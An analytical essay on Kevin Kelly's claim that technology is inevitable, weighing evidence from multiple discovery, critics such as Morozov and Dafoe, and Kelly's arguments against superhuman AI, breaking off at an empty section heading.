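# Kevin Kelly's claim that technology is inevitable, and its use against pausing AI

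## Kelly's argument up to 2010: technology as an evolving system

Kevin Kelly is an American writer on technology who helped launch *Wired* magazine in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999. He earlier worked on the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide in which readers recommended tools to each other. His best-known claim, the inevitability thesis, is that the general kinds of technology arrive sooner or later whatever people decide, but people can still choose their particular forms. The thesis is now relevant to whether anyone could halt work on more capable AI, but Kelly first argued for it on his blog and then in a book, using evidence from telephones, light bulbs and Stone Age tools.

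### The technium and its "wants"

"Technium" is Kelly's word for all human technologies taken together as one interdependent system with tendencies of its own. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) illustrates this interdependence with a hammer and a saw. It takes a saw to cut the hammer's handle and a hammer to pound the saw's blade. More advanced devices depend on far more technologies. At a Carnegie Council talk on the day the book came out, Kelly held up his phone and guessed that it required about 1,000 others. The technium also includes software, law, works of art and the patent system. Kelly considered calling all this "culture" but decided against it because the word leaves out the way inventions prompt further inventions.

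When Kelly writes that the technium "wants" something, he means that it drifts in some directions more readily than in others. He does not think it is conscious. At the Carnegie Council, he compared it to a plant leaning towards the light. He thinks any large connected system sorts itself into levels and keeps itself going, and he lists these among the technium's wants, along with greater complexity, diversity and specialisation. He defends the word "wants" by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. The signs of autonomy include self-repair, self-maintenance and self-improvement, and he admits that no existing technology shows all of them. A drone, for example, can steer itself but cannot repair itself.

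Much of this is metaphor, and Kelly's thesis doesn't need most of it. A river also has a direction. Kelly needs to show that technology has a tendency that persists when people try to change it, and whether it does is a question about history.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or that it drives social change, or both. Kelly holds a qualified version of the first claim, since he thinks the details of each invention depend on people and circumstance. He also accepts the second. The introduction to Kelly's *The Technium* (2014), a piece for the website Edge, quotes him on the premise behind *Wired*, that technology "would become the central driver of our culture".

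### What Kelly took from technology's critics

Kelly took much of this picture from people who feared what they were describing. In a later interview, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, he credits Langdon Winner, a political theorist, Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology and cities, and Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23. As Kelly reads them, all three argued that because artefacts depend on one another, the whole system has a growing agency of its own, and he found this argument convincing.

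Kelly's debt to Kaczynski is his most awkward and best documented. In *The Unabomber Was Right*, a post on his blog The Technium, which Boing Boing (2009) excerpted that February, Kelly agrees with Kaczynski's manifesto that "technical necessity" guides the system independently of human desire. He also finds it hard to dispute Kaczynski's forecast that people will hand more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer switch them off. Kelly repeats both concessions in the book.

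Kelly and Kaczynski disagree about what the system does to people. Kaczynski held that technology takes away freedom and so must be abolished entirely. Kelly sees the technium as an extension of the process that produced life, and thinks it gives people more options. His main evidence is that young people all over the world leave villages they love for cities, because cities offer more choices. He grants that technology also removes some choices. Vaccination and sewage treatment were once optional, and people who refuse to drive have a harder time once everyone else has a car. But he says the gains exceed the losses.

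One of Kelly's arguments for that balance is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. He writes that "our continued embrace of more technology is further proof" that people have weighed the matter and approve. But if the technium would keep growing whether or not people approved, its growth is poor evidence of their approval. The migrants are better evidence, because each of them chose between two existing places. Their choices show that people prefer more technology to less at a given moment, but not that the system as a whole serves them.

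### From evolution to invention

The book's main argument begins with convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same form. Ichthyosaurs, which were reptiles, and porpoises, which are mammals, both descend from four-legged land animals, and both evolved fins. Rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein, arose twice out of an enormous number of possible proteins. Kelly attributes such repeats to physics, chemistry and geometry, which rule out most conceivable forms, and to the way genes and metabolic pathways interlock, which favours a few of those that remain. He acknowledges that orthodox biology gives luck a much larger role.

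He then applies the point to technology. In Cool Tools' *What Technology Wants*, his own list of the book's claims, he calls technology "the 7th kingdom of life" and says that technologies cannot be banned. Inventions are made of the same matter as organisms and face the same physical limits. Like a species, an invention also needs others to exist first. A society must control fire before it can work metal, and work metal before it can have electricity. Kelly therefore concludes that if history ran again, the same kinds of technology would appear in roughly the same order. In his piece for Edge, he extends the prediction to a million inhabited planets, where he would expect pottery to come before electronics.

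This still leaves room for variation, and the book accounts for it with three forces that act on every invention:

- **Structure** is the part Kelly calls inevitable: the laws of physics, together with the tendency of complex systems to organise themselves in certain ways.
- **History** is the weight of what people have already built. Cheap air-conditioning filled the American South with suburbs because the highways were there, and in a country without cars it would have had other effects.
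- **Intention** is what people choose, singly and through politics. Kelly's example is North Korea, which appears from orbit as a dark patch among lit neighbours because of its government's policies.

That last example suggests that intention can have a large effect, since a whole country can go largely without a kind of technology that exists and is well understood.

I think the comparison with biology is weakest here, and Kelly's own diagrams show why. The third force is natural selection in living things, but he replaces it with human intention in technology. He attributes the fins of both ichthyosaurs and porpoises mainly to their common environment, in which the same adaptations brought the same advantages, and this is an explanation by natural selection. Convergence between animals therefore cannot by itself show how far human choices will converge. People everywhere need food, shelter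 and ways to talk over a distance, and their choices may well converge for that reason, but the evidence has to come from the history of invention.

### The record of inventions

In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), a long post from the year before the book, Kelly grants that convincing proof would require running history more than once. He instead offers as evidence growth curves that hold steady whatever people do, inventions that appear in a similar order on separate continents, and inventions that several people make independently.

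Kelly's favourite growth curve is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He guesses that a world under Soviet-style planning would still have followed it, "maybe with a doubling time of five years". He estimates that computing power grew about 30 million times over the five decades from 1965, which means it doubled every two years. If it had doubled every five years, it would have grown only about 1,000 times over the same period. If politics can change the pace that much, the fixed direction of technology determines rather little about what technology people have at any given date.

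Prehistoric continents come closer to a repeated experiment than modern technology does. Kelly told Noahpinion that studying the single modern technium is "an N=1 study, which yields meager reliable rules", but that prehistory had five techniums because Africa, Asia, Europe, Australia and the Americas were hardly in contact. He said about 60 ancient technologies, including pottery, weaving and the domestication of dogs, appeared in a similar order on each continent.

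*Progression of the Inevitable* cites the archaeologist John Rowe's list of 60 cultural traits common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, from slingshots to bronze mirrors. The list does not show the order in which the traits appeared. The evidence on order comes from another archaeologist, John Troeng, who catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Kelly compared the regional sequences and found a correlation of 0.93, which fell to 0.85 when he added the Americas. He and a librarian, Michelle McGinnis, then compiled 83 later inventions that appeared on more than one continent and again found a similar order, though he says their independence is less certain.

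A correlation of 0.93 is high, but several things would raise it even if the thesis were false. Some inventions depend on earlier ones, as textiles depend on thread. Kelly recognises this but replies that other regularities, such as rock art always preceding sewing, have no such explanation. The catalogue also covers a very long time, and any two lists that run from stone flakes to metalwork will correlate fairly well. More seriously, Troeng's list includes only innovations that all three regions produced, so it leaves out anything that one region invented and the others never did. Only 22 of the 53 appeared in the Americas. The list is good evidence about the order in which shared inventions came, but much weaker evidence that regions were bound to produce the same ones.

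### From multiple discovery to inevitability

Kelly relies most on multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Kelly cites the historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, who list 23 inventors of the incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison. He thinks the electric bulb was inevitable but Edison's carbonised bamboo filament was not. In 2016 he restated this as a distinction between kinds of technology and particular products.

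Perhaps Kelly's clearest case comes from secret wartime research. According to Kelly, the historian Spencer Weart found that six teams separately derived the four-factor formula, which is used to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Three teams were in the United States, and there was one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. The teams wrote the formula differently and valued it differently. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those made the bomb. Kelly concludes that how an inevitable thing turns out is often more important to people than the fact that it comes.

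In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks and published a list of such multiples. The list has 148 entries, according to Malcolm Gladwell, whom Kelly quotes in The Technium's *Simultaneous Invention*. Kelly says it covers the years from 1420 to 1901, an average of about one case every three years. The list shows that multiples happen, but not what share of inventions they make up, because Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that only one person made. Clancy takes up that question in *How common is independent discovery?*

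Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that the lists undercount multiples, because many researchers drop a project when they see that someone else is ahead, and others never publish. On this view, discoveries with one known author are ones that other people would also have made, or did make without publishing. Survey evidence gives him some support. Kelly reports that of 1,718 American scientists whom Warren Hagstrom questioned in 1974, 46% believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16% three times or more. But these are percentages of scientists, not of discoveries, so someone who has made forty findings and lost one to a rival counts among the 46%.

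The psychologist Dean Simonton asked whether chance alone could produce the pattern. He combined the 1922 list with others, for a total of 1,546 cases by Kelly's figure, and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts fit a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when there are many independent chances for it. Kelly takes this as support for his claim, reasoning that if luck decides who finds what, individual inventors are replaceable and the invention will come without any one of them.

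The same curve has a less welcome consequence for him. Suppose that possible devices attract independent inventions at random, with a mean of *m* for each device in some period. The probability that a device gets exactly *k* inventions is then *m*^*k* *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!. With a mean of 0.8, this gives:

| Independent inventions in the period | Share of possible devices |
|---|---|
| None | 44.9% |
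| One | 35.9% |
| Two | 14.4% |
| Three | 3.8% |
| Four or more | 0.9% |

About 19% of the devices have two or more inventors, enough to fill many pages with stories like Bell and Gray's, but about 45% have none. Historians never see that top row, because a device nobody thought of leaves no record. They can only infer it from the rows below, and the inference counts against inevitability, at least within the period. For 95% of possible devices to appear, the mean number of inventors per device would have to be about 3, and about 84% of the inventions people made would then be multiples. With a mean of 0.8, the figure is 35%. The case for inevitability therefore depends heavily on how common multiples are, which a collection of striking examples cannot show.

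No single mean fits every device. With a mean of 0.8, the chance of any device attracting 24 inventors, as the light bulb did, is effectively zero. The bulb's mean must have been far higher, and its invention was probably close to certain once people had batteries and vacuum pumps. Some kinds of technology do look inevitable in this sense, as Kelly claims. But the bulb does not show that kinds of technology in general are inevitable, since it is famous partly because so many people invented it.

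Kelly would probably answer that the 45% of devices without an inventor are only late. The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* quotes him as saying that the technium's inevitabilities "are not scheduled prophesies" and resemble a pent-up urge. He could be right if the mean stays at 0.8 in every period, because the share of devices still without an inventor then falls to 20% after two periods and 4% after four. But once people have settled on one way of doing a job, they may stop looking for others, which would lower the mean. If the mean halves with each period, about a fifth of the possible devices are never invented.

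It is hard to see what could refute the answer, since it sets no deadline. Kelly gives the example of the picture phone, which an artist sketched in 1878 and the German post office demonstrated in 1938. AT&T put it on sale after the 1964 World's Fair, attracted about 500 subscribers, and gave up ten years later. By 2010 Kelly could make free video calls to his daughter in Shanghai, but he noted that few people bothered. He calls the story evidence both for and against the device being inevitable. Part of the problem is that he uses "inevitable" in two senses. In the weaker sense, which he calls trivial, someone somewhere builds a prototype. In the stronger sense, the technology comes into common use with a momentum that "mere social whims" cannot divert. Multiple discovery is mostly evidence for the weaker sense.

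The wheel raises the same difficulty over a much longer span. *Progression of the Inevitable* dates it to about 3000 BCE in the Old World. In the ancient Americas, archaeologists have found wheels only on toys, and no carts or potter's wheels. Kelly uses this gap to argue that American technology developed independently, since people who had borrowed everything else would have borrowed the wheel too. He does not count the gap against his thesis. Yet the toys show that people in the Americas had the idea, and they still had no working cart more than four thousand years after the wheel appeared in the Old World.

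## Scholars' objections and Kelly's restatement, 2010 to 2016

Most of the first reviewers of *What Technology Wants* objected to the technium, the single system that Kelly says all technologies form. The reviewers spent little time on his lists of simultaneous inventors.

### An old idea that used to frighten people

In *e-Salvation*, a long review published in The New Republic in March 2011, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argues that Kelly had mostly renamed an old idea. Nineteenth-century German writers already used the word *Technik* for all the arts of material production as a whole. Later European thinkers, including Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, held that this whole was becoming autonomous, and most found the prospect terrifying. Morozov says that even Kelly's argument from multiple discovery comes from Ellul. He thinks Kelly's only real addition is the link to biological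 evolution, and that this link removes most of the idea's critical value. Joseph Reagle, who studies online culture, complains more mildly that Kelly, in an appendix, recommends a well-known collection of essays on technological determinism but never addresses its arguments.

Kelly admits in his bibliography that the claim is old, but an old claim can still be true. He learned part of the picture from these writers, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence, though he could still cite Ellul, who had no wish to celebrate technology and yet described a system that reinforces itself. These writers feared the system, which shows that the description alone cannot settle whether to welcome it. Ellul accepted that technology made lives longer and more comfortable, but he thought people underestimated what they lost in exchange.

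### Does technology have a direction?

Reagle calls Kelly's technium "teleonomic", meaning that it develops towards a built-in level of organisation, somewhat as an embryo develops towards an adult form. Kelly's case for this depends on biology. Early Indications' *Review Essay* (2010) quotes him as reasoning that if natural evolution has an internal direction, it is easier to see the technium extending it. Most biologists do not accept that evolution has such a direction. Morozov adds that a real parallel with Darwin would need technological counterparts of variation, selection and retention. Kelly instead compares evolution and technology by their complexity, diversity and progress, which are the features of evolution that biologists dispute.

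Kelly could give up the claim that the technium has a built-in direction and keep most of his thesis. The earliest tools were about as simple as tools can be, so if people kept changing them at random, some would have become more complex even without a drive towards complexity. But he would lose a reason for optimism, because he thinks that direction is mostly good.

Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, is friendlier. In *Technophilia's Big Tent*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls the book "a plea for nuanced optimism" and stresses that Kelly wants people to make better choices, not to submit to trends. But he doubts Kelly's belief that technology favours democracy and equality. When the Plains Indians acquired horses in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, they became more likely to make war on one another. Slaveholders and modern tyrants were often early adopters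 of new technology. Tenner wonders whether the technium favours whatever social order advances it fastest at the time.

He also lists technologies that were late. Engineers had announced fusion and thorium reactors with great optimism in the later twentieth century, and both were progressing slowly. American regulators approved less than half as many new drugs in 2006–2009 as in 1996–1999. Kelly's thesis doesn't include deadlines, so these delays don't refute it, but they suggest that little can be inferred about any one technology from general momentum.

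### Who acts when "technology" acts?

Shortly before Kelly's book came out, a blogger at The New Atlantis contrasted its title with a passage by Leo Marx, another historian of technology. Marx, who was not writing about Kelly, objected to the habit of making "technology" the subject of active verbs. His example was the stock statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. Marx argued that this wording draws attention away from the economic and political relations that caused the upheaval.

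The sentence leaves out the people and institutions that acted. Landowners bought the machines and dismissed their sharecroppers. Manufacturers spent years developing a picker that worked. From 1933 the federal government paid owners to plant less cotton, which reduced their need for tenants. Southern states enforced segregation, northern factories were hiring, and the migrants themselves decided to go. The order of events is also wrong, because more than a million black southerners had already left before manufacturers began selling the machine in large numbers in the 1940s.

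Marx thought the word "technology" was "peculiarly susceptible to reification", as The Frailest Thing's *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Technology?* quotes him. To reify an abstraction is to treat it as a thing, which Kelly does deliberately with "the technium". Morozov sees the same problem in Kelly's remark that people can adapt their laws to technology's "ordained trajectories". He asks whether Facebook's attempt to redefine privacy was such a trajectory or just a company pursuing profit. He also cites a 2007 estimate that some fifty thousand minors were mining cobalt, a battery ingredient, in the Democratic Republic of Congo or Zambia, and says that an appeal to evolution excuses the mining companies too easily. Early Indications similarly says Kelly's account largely leaves out profit and war, although governments have paid for a great deal of technology to kill people.

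Kelly includes all this in the third of the three forces that he says act on every invention, society's "collective free will". But that phrase treats the mining company and the child miner as if they made one choice together. David Banks, who works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies produce knowledge and machines, raises a similar objection in The Society Pages' *A Review of Kevin Kelly’s What Technology Wants*. Kelly says that technology lets "us" live better, and Banks asks whether "us" includes the Chinese workers who assemble iPads. He compares Kelly's global averages to the statistics that Charles Dickens attacked for hiding the poor. He also objects that Kelly counts moral progress as a technology, which makes any attempt to slow technology look like an attempt to slow human betterment.

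Banks unfairly reads Kelly as advising people to leave technology alone. A commenter under the review pointed to Kelly's admiration for the Amish, who try a device, judge what it does to family and community, and decide together whether to allow it. However, Kelly does not think humanity can wait fifty or a hundred years to see how a technology turns out. He recommends trying new ideas immediately and correcting harms quickly. Banks's worry applies to that advice too, since poor communities often cannot detect a hazard near their homes, let alone prove it. But his objection is mainly about whether technology does good, and for whom, and a harmful technology could still be inevitable.

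Marx's objection addresses the thesis more directly, but naming the people responsible doesn't show that they could have acted differently. One reader of the blog post answered Marx with the example of steel weapons. People chose to forge them, but once one army had steel, its neighbours were less free to do without it. Likewise, if every landowner who refused the cotton picker would have lost money to those who bought it, the outcome did not depend much on who the landowners were.

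### Competition as the mechanism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts of technological determinism, summarised in StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism*. In a normative account, technology seems autonomous because a society has made efficiency its goal and stopped applying ethical and political standards. In a nomological account, the determinism comes from laws of nature, regardless of what people value. In an unintended-consequences account, inventions have effects nobody planned.

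Kelly's thesis is mainly nomological. In Business901's *Can Kevin Kelly Predict the Future* (2016), he says the forces he describes come from the nature of chips, wires and electrons, and are "kind of independent of what human institutions do with them". But some of his evidence fits a normative account better. Villagers who move to cities for more options are acting on what they value, and physics doesn't guarantee that people will always value having more options.

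Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, offered a different mechanism in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Dafoe says that scholars who study an invention close up find people making decisions, while those who compare centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares the split to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves and dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern but can't explain it yet.

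Dafoe attributes the trends in technology to military and economic competition. A new technology only gives groups an option, and many may decline it. But once one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, that group can take customers, land or resources from the others, who must adopt the technology too or accept these losses. Eventually groups learn to anticipate this pressure and adopt new technologies early, so an observer may see little open conflict.

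A calculation shows how this could make a technology look inevitable. Suppose that adopters start with 1% of a region's resources, and that the ratio of their resources to everyone else's grows by 2% a year. After *t* years the ratio is 1.02^*t* / 99, and adopters hold 99% of the resources after about 460 years. If the ratio grows by 10% a year, they reach 99% in about 96 years. Starting with 0.1% adds about 117 years at the slower rate. The initial choices of most groups therefore affect when adopters come to hold nearly all the resources much more than whether they do, and this can happen without anyone wanting it. But if the technology gives no advantage, the ratio doesn't change.

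Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return the next year with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan could keep to its choice only as long as stronger countries left it alone. That is a real limit, but two centuries is a long time to go without a useful weapon.

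The case also suggests that the pressure is weaker on a country that is hard to invade, as Japan was as an island. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, made a similar point about modern Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and doesn't plan its cities around the threat of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but added that governments still respond to talk of falling behind an adversary. His mechanism would also weaken if a technology harmed its adopters more than it helped them, or if an agreement held back every group able to adopt it first. Whether AI developers could keep such an agreement is a central question in the dispute over a pause.

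Dafoe's account explains why a technology spreads beyond its first prototypes to people who didn't want it, which multiple discovery could not explain. It also predicts exceptions where there is little pressure to adopt a technology. The picture phone gave its early users little advantage, and a cart may have been of little use in ancient Mexico, where people had no large animals to pull it. Kelly, by contrast, has to treat such cases as delays.

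Scholars also disagree about the political effects of technological determinism. Marx feared that belief in technology's power relieves citizens of hard decisions and makes them feel more helpless. Dotson (2015), writing on how people come to believe certain technologies are unavoidable, says scholars widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in determinism. Dafoe replies that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste their effort where the system is most resistant to change. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how strong competition is in a given case.

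### *The Inevitable*: kinds and particular products

Kelly restated his thesis in *The Inevitable* (2016), which describes twelve trends that he expects to shape the next thirty years: becoming, cognifying, flowing, screening, accessing, sharing, filtering, remixing, interacting, tracking, questioning and beginning. "Cognifying" means adding cheap AI to everything, and "accessing" means paying to use films or cars instead of owning them. The thirty-year time frame improves on the earlier book because it gives readers a date by which to check his predictions.

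Kelly says that the direction of each trend is fixed but its details are not. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compares technology to raindrops in a valley, which all run downhill, though nobody can predict their exact paths. He says that telephones and the internet were inevitable, but the iPhone and Twitter were not. People still have to decide whether the internet will be open or closed, he says, and their decision will make a huge difference. He calls influencing such details steering, and thinks people can do it only by using a technology.

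He repeated these examples in other interviews. He told Newsweek that other planets would have telephone systems, but that particular products and institutions are "completely unpredictable". Later, in *Episode 75* of Voices in AI, he rejected a "hard" inevitability, in which a rerun of history would produce Facebook again, in favour of a "soft" one, in which only the large forms would recur. On this view, AI is inevitable, but specific "species" of AI are not.

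The telephone is Kelly's best example, because he states its preconditions, electricity and wires, and because Bell and Gray invented it independently. The internet is a less clear case. Researchers in the United States and Britain independently worked out how to send data in packets in the 1960s, which suggests that some kind of computer network was likely. It does not show that a single worldwide network open to almost anyone was likely, and Kelly himself treats openness as a choice. On The Art of Manliness podcast, he said that four-legged animals were inevitable and the zebra was not. But four-legged vertebrates inherited their limbs from a common ancestor, so they don't show that the form evolved repeatedly.

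The distinction answers some of the critics. Morozov had used the QWERTY keyboard as a counterexample, arguing that it beat the better Dvorak layout because it reached the market first and had more influential backers. Kelly can reply that typing keyboards were the inevitable kind of technology and QWERTY was one particular form of it. He can say the same of social networks and Facebook's privacy rules. But this reply leaves to human choice most of what Morozov and Banks cared about, including who owns a technology and whom it harms. Kelly agrees that the specifics "matter to us a lot", but the more of them he leaves open, the less his claim of inevitability implies.

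### How broad is a kind?

Early Indications had already called Kelly's core hypothesis untestable in 2010, and the restatement only partly fixes this. If someone draws a kind broadly enough, almost any history will contain an example of it. If they draw it narrowly, it begins to look like a particular product. Kelly gives no rule for where to stop, so a defender can always move a failed prediction from one side to the other. AI shows how much depends on the wording:

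| What someone calls inevitable | What its arrival depends on |
|---|---|
| Machines that do some work that once took human thought | Very little, since even a mechanical calculator qualifies |
| Programs that learn from data using neural networks | A few ideas and cheap enough computing |
| Very large models | Someone willing to pay for enormous amounts of computing |
| Very large models trained by a few firms | Investors, chip supply, and laws on competition and safety |

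The evidence for the second row is fairly good. Dafoe points out that researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make those ideas useful. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone was likely to find working methods within a limited period. In terms of the earlier calculation on multiple discovery, falling prices raise the average number of inventors per device.

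That argument extends only partly to very large models. A model of any fixed size gets cheaper to train as computing improves, so more people could build it. But only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models of a given year. Whether those models appear that year depends on a few budgets, which company boards and governments can change.

The last row is about institutions, which Kelly told Newsweek he does not try to predict. The cost of training might always concentrate the work in a few firms. But anyone arguing this would have to show it from the economics of training, because we cannot infer from the history of the telephone how many companies will build the largest models.

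## Kelly's case against superhuman AI, 2017 to 2026

Kelly says that AI is inevitable, but he doesn't extend that claim to superhuman AI, meaning AI that exceeds people in all or nearly all kinds of thinking. Shortly before April 2017, nine experts on a conference panel all agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far away. Kelly (2017) answered in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*, that this view was closer to a religious belief than a scientific one. The title refers to islanders in Micronesia who prayed for the return of the aircraft that had dropped goods there during the Second World War.

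In the copy on his blog, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly lists five assumptions that he thinks believers make, and answers with five "heresies":

| Assumption Kelly attributes to believers | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
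| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, mainly argued that someone could expect superhuman AI without making most of these assumptions. A superintelligence need not think like a person or improve forever, because "it only needs to outperform us". On this view, superintelligence could still exist if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, apart from his remark that "smarter than humans" means nothing.

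### Can anything be smarter than people?

Kelly says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of animal thinking but no common one. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly therefore expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions, but says "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to physical work, where machines as a class outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

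The Princeton reply leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but denies that this would make the comparison meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and judgement, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the reply's author, because each is better at all four skills.

In general, one system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Nobody has to combine the dimensions into one quantity to see this, and no weighting of them can reverse it. Weights matter only when each system wins somewhere, as with A and B in this invented example:

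| System | Proofs | Translation | Equal weights | 80% proofs | 80% translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 82 | 58 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

People and AI in 2017 were like A and B, and Kelly was right that which one to call smarter depended on what the speaker cared about. But he gives no reason in this part of the essay why a system like C could not exist.

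A reader of the Princeton post raised a better objection, asking whether we know which skills make up intelligence, as we do fairly well for centre fielding. Without a list of those skills, nobody could confirm that a machine beats people at all of them. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) partly avoids the problem by describing superintelligence as systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody can list every cognitive task either, but people can test machines on a great many, including the ones they do for a living.

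Kelly says the question he hears most often is whether AI will take people's jobs and resources and drive them extinct. An AI might not need to surpass people at everything to do that. Squirrels remember where acorns are better than people do, but people still decide which woods to cut down.

### What a single index can show

AI researchers now publish the kind of overall score that Kelly said did not exist. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best.

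An index would count against Kelly if it predicted most of a model's results on separate tests. Its existence alone doesn't refute him, since anyone can average two unrelated scores, as the table above does for A and B. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, gives some evidence of this kind of prediction. He says that across the generations from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. He adds that psychologists have found a general factor, a tendency for scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together, in rats and primates as well as in people. The primate study came out in 2011, so Kelly's claim about animals was already too strong when he made it.

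These correlations are limited as evidence. Newer models have had more data and computing power, which could improve unrelated skills together. An index also leaves out any skill that its benchmarks don't test. The ranking of the top models depends on the index, too. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but is three points behind on one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

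Intelligence probably has many dimensions, with AI's scores on them strongly correlated. Kelly's description of intelligence would then be right, but the conclusion he draws from it would be weaker. A system like C becomes easier to build if the same changes improve most skills together.

Other people still defend views close to Kelly's. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks the idea of intelligence is a problem and that AI makers understand it too narrowly. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a September 2026 open letter, which Alexander quotes, that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and not others. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the subject at length that November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock scorecard in Rand's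 voice, awards Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir".

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical. He is right that the ordinary sense is enough to rank C above A, but it isn't enough to predict how far the improvement will go.

### Trade-offs, silicon and deduction

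Kelly does have an engineering argument against systems like C. He says designers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. In 2023 he told Noahpinion to expect thousands of species of AI, each engineered for different ways of thinking and "smart in many things and stupid in others".

But such trade-offs apply to a fixed amount of resources. Suppose a mind divides its resources between two skills, and its ability at each equals the number of units it assigns to that skill. A person with 10 units can reach 5 and 5. A machine with 100 units can reach 50 and 50, which beats the person at both skills but loses to a specialist that puts all 100 into one. AI developers do have more resources than evolution had. Kelly (2026), in *Most Improbable Agent of You*, says the brain runs on 25 watts and the largest AI systems use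 gigawatts. One gigawatt would power 40 million brains.

In 2017 Kelly also predicted that none of the coming AIs would be general purpose. By October 2026 he was calling the leading models "generalists", trained on everything and aimed at all problems, though he still wanted more specialised ones.

Kelly's argument about silicon concerns whether machines can copy human thought, not whether they can outperform it. The Church–Turing thesis implies that any general-purpose computer can run any computation another can, given unlimited memory and time. Kelly objects that real machines have neither. A silicon copy of human thought might run too slowly to be useful, and a copy in brain-like tissue would be very expensive when, as he says, people can already make a human in nine months. This is a fair reason to expect that AIs will think differently from people. Kelly compares this with flight,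 where inventors began with flapping wings and ended up with propellers and fixed wings. Although aircraft can't land on a twig, they fly faster and carry more than any bird.

In the same 2023 interview, Kelly said that out of perhaps a dozen modes of human thinking, people had synthesised two, perception and pattern matching, and had made no real progress on symbolic logic or deductive reasoning. The second part of this claim was too sweeping even then. Programs were proving theorems in the 1950s, and in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra. Kelly's claim was closer to the truth if he meant only the neural networks behind chatbots.

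It is no longer true of those either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. An OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

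The models may reach these proofs by very good pattern matching. Kelly remarked in 2023 that chess, Go, painting and writing had all turned out to be "more mechanical than we thought", and he could now add proof to the list. But if pattern matching can produce these proofs, the lack of a separate faculty for deduction doesn't limit what AI can deduce.

### Limits and growth

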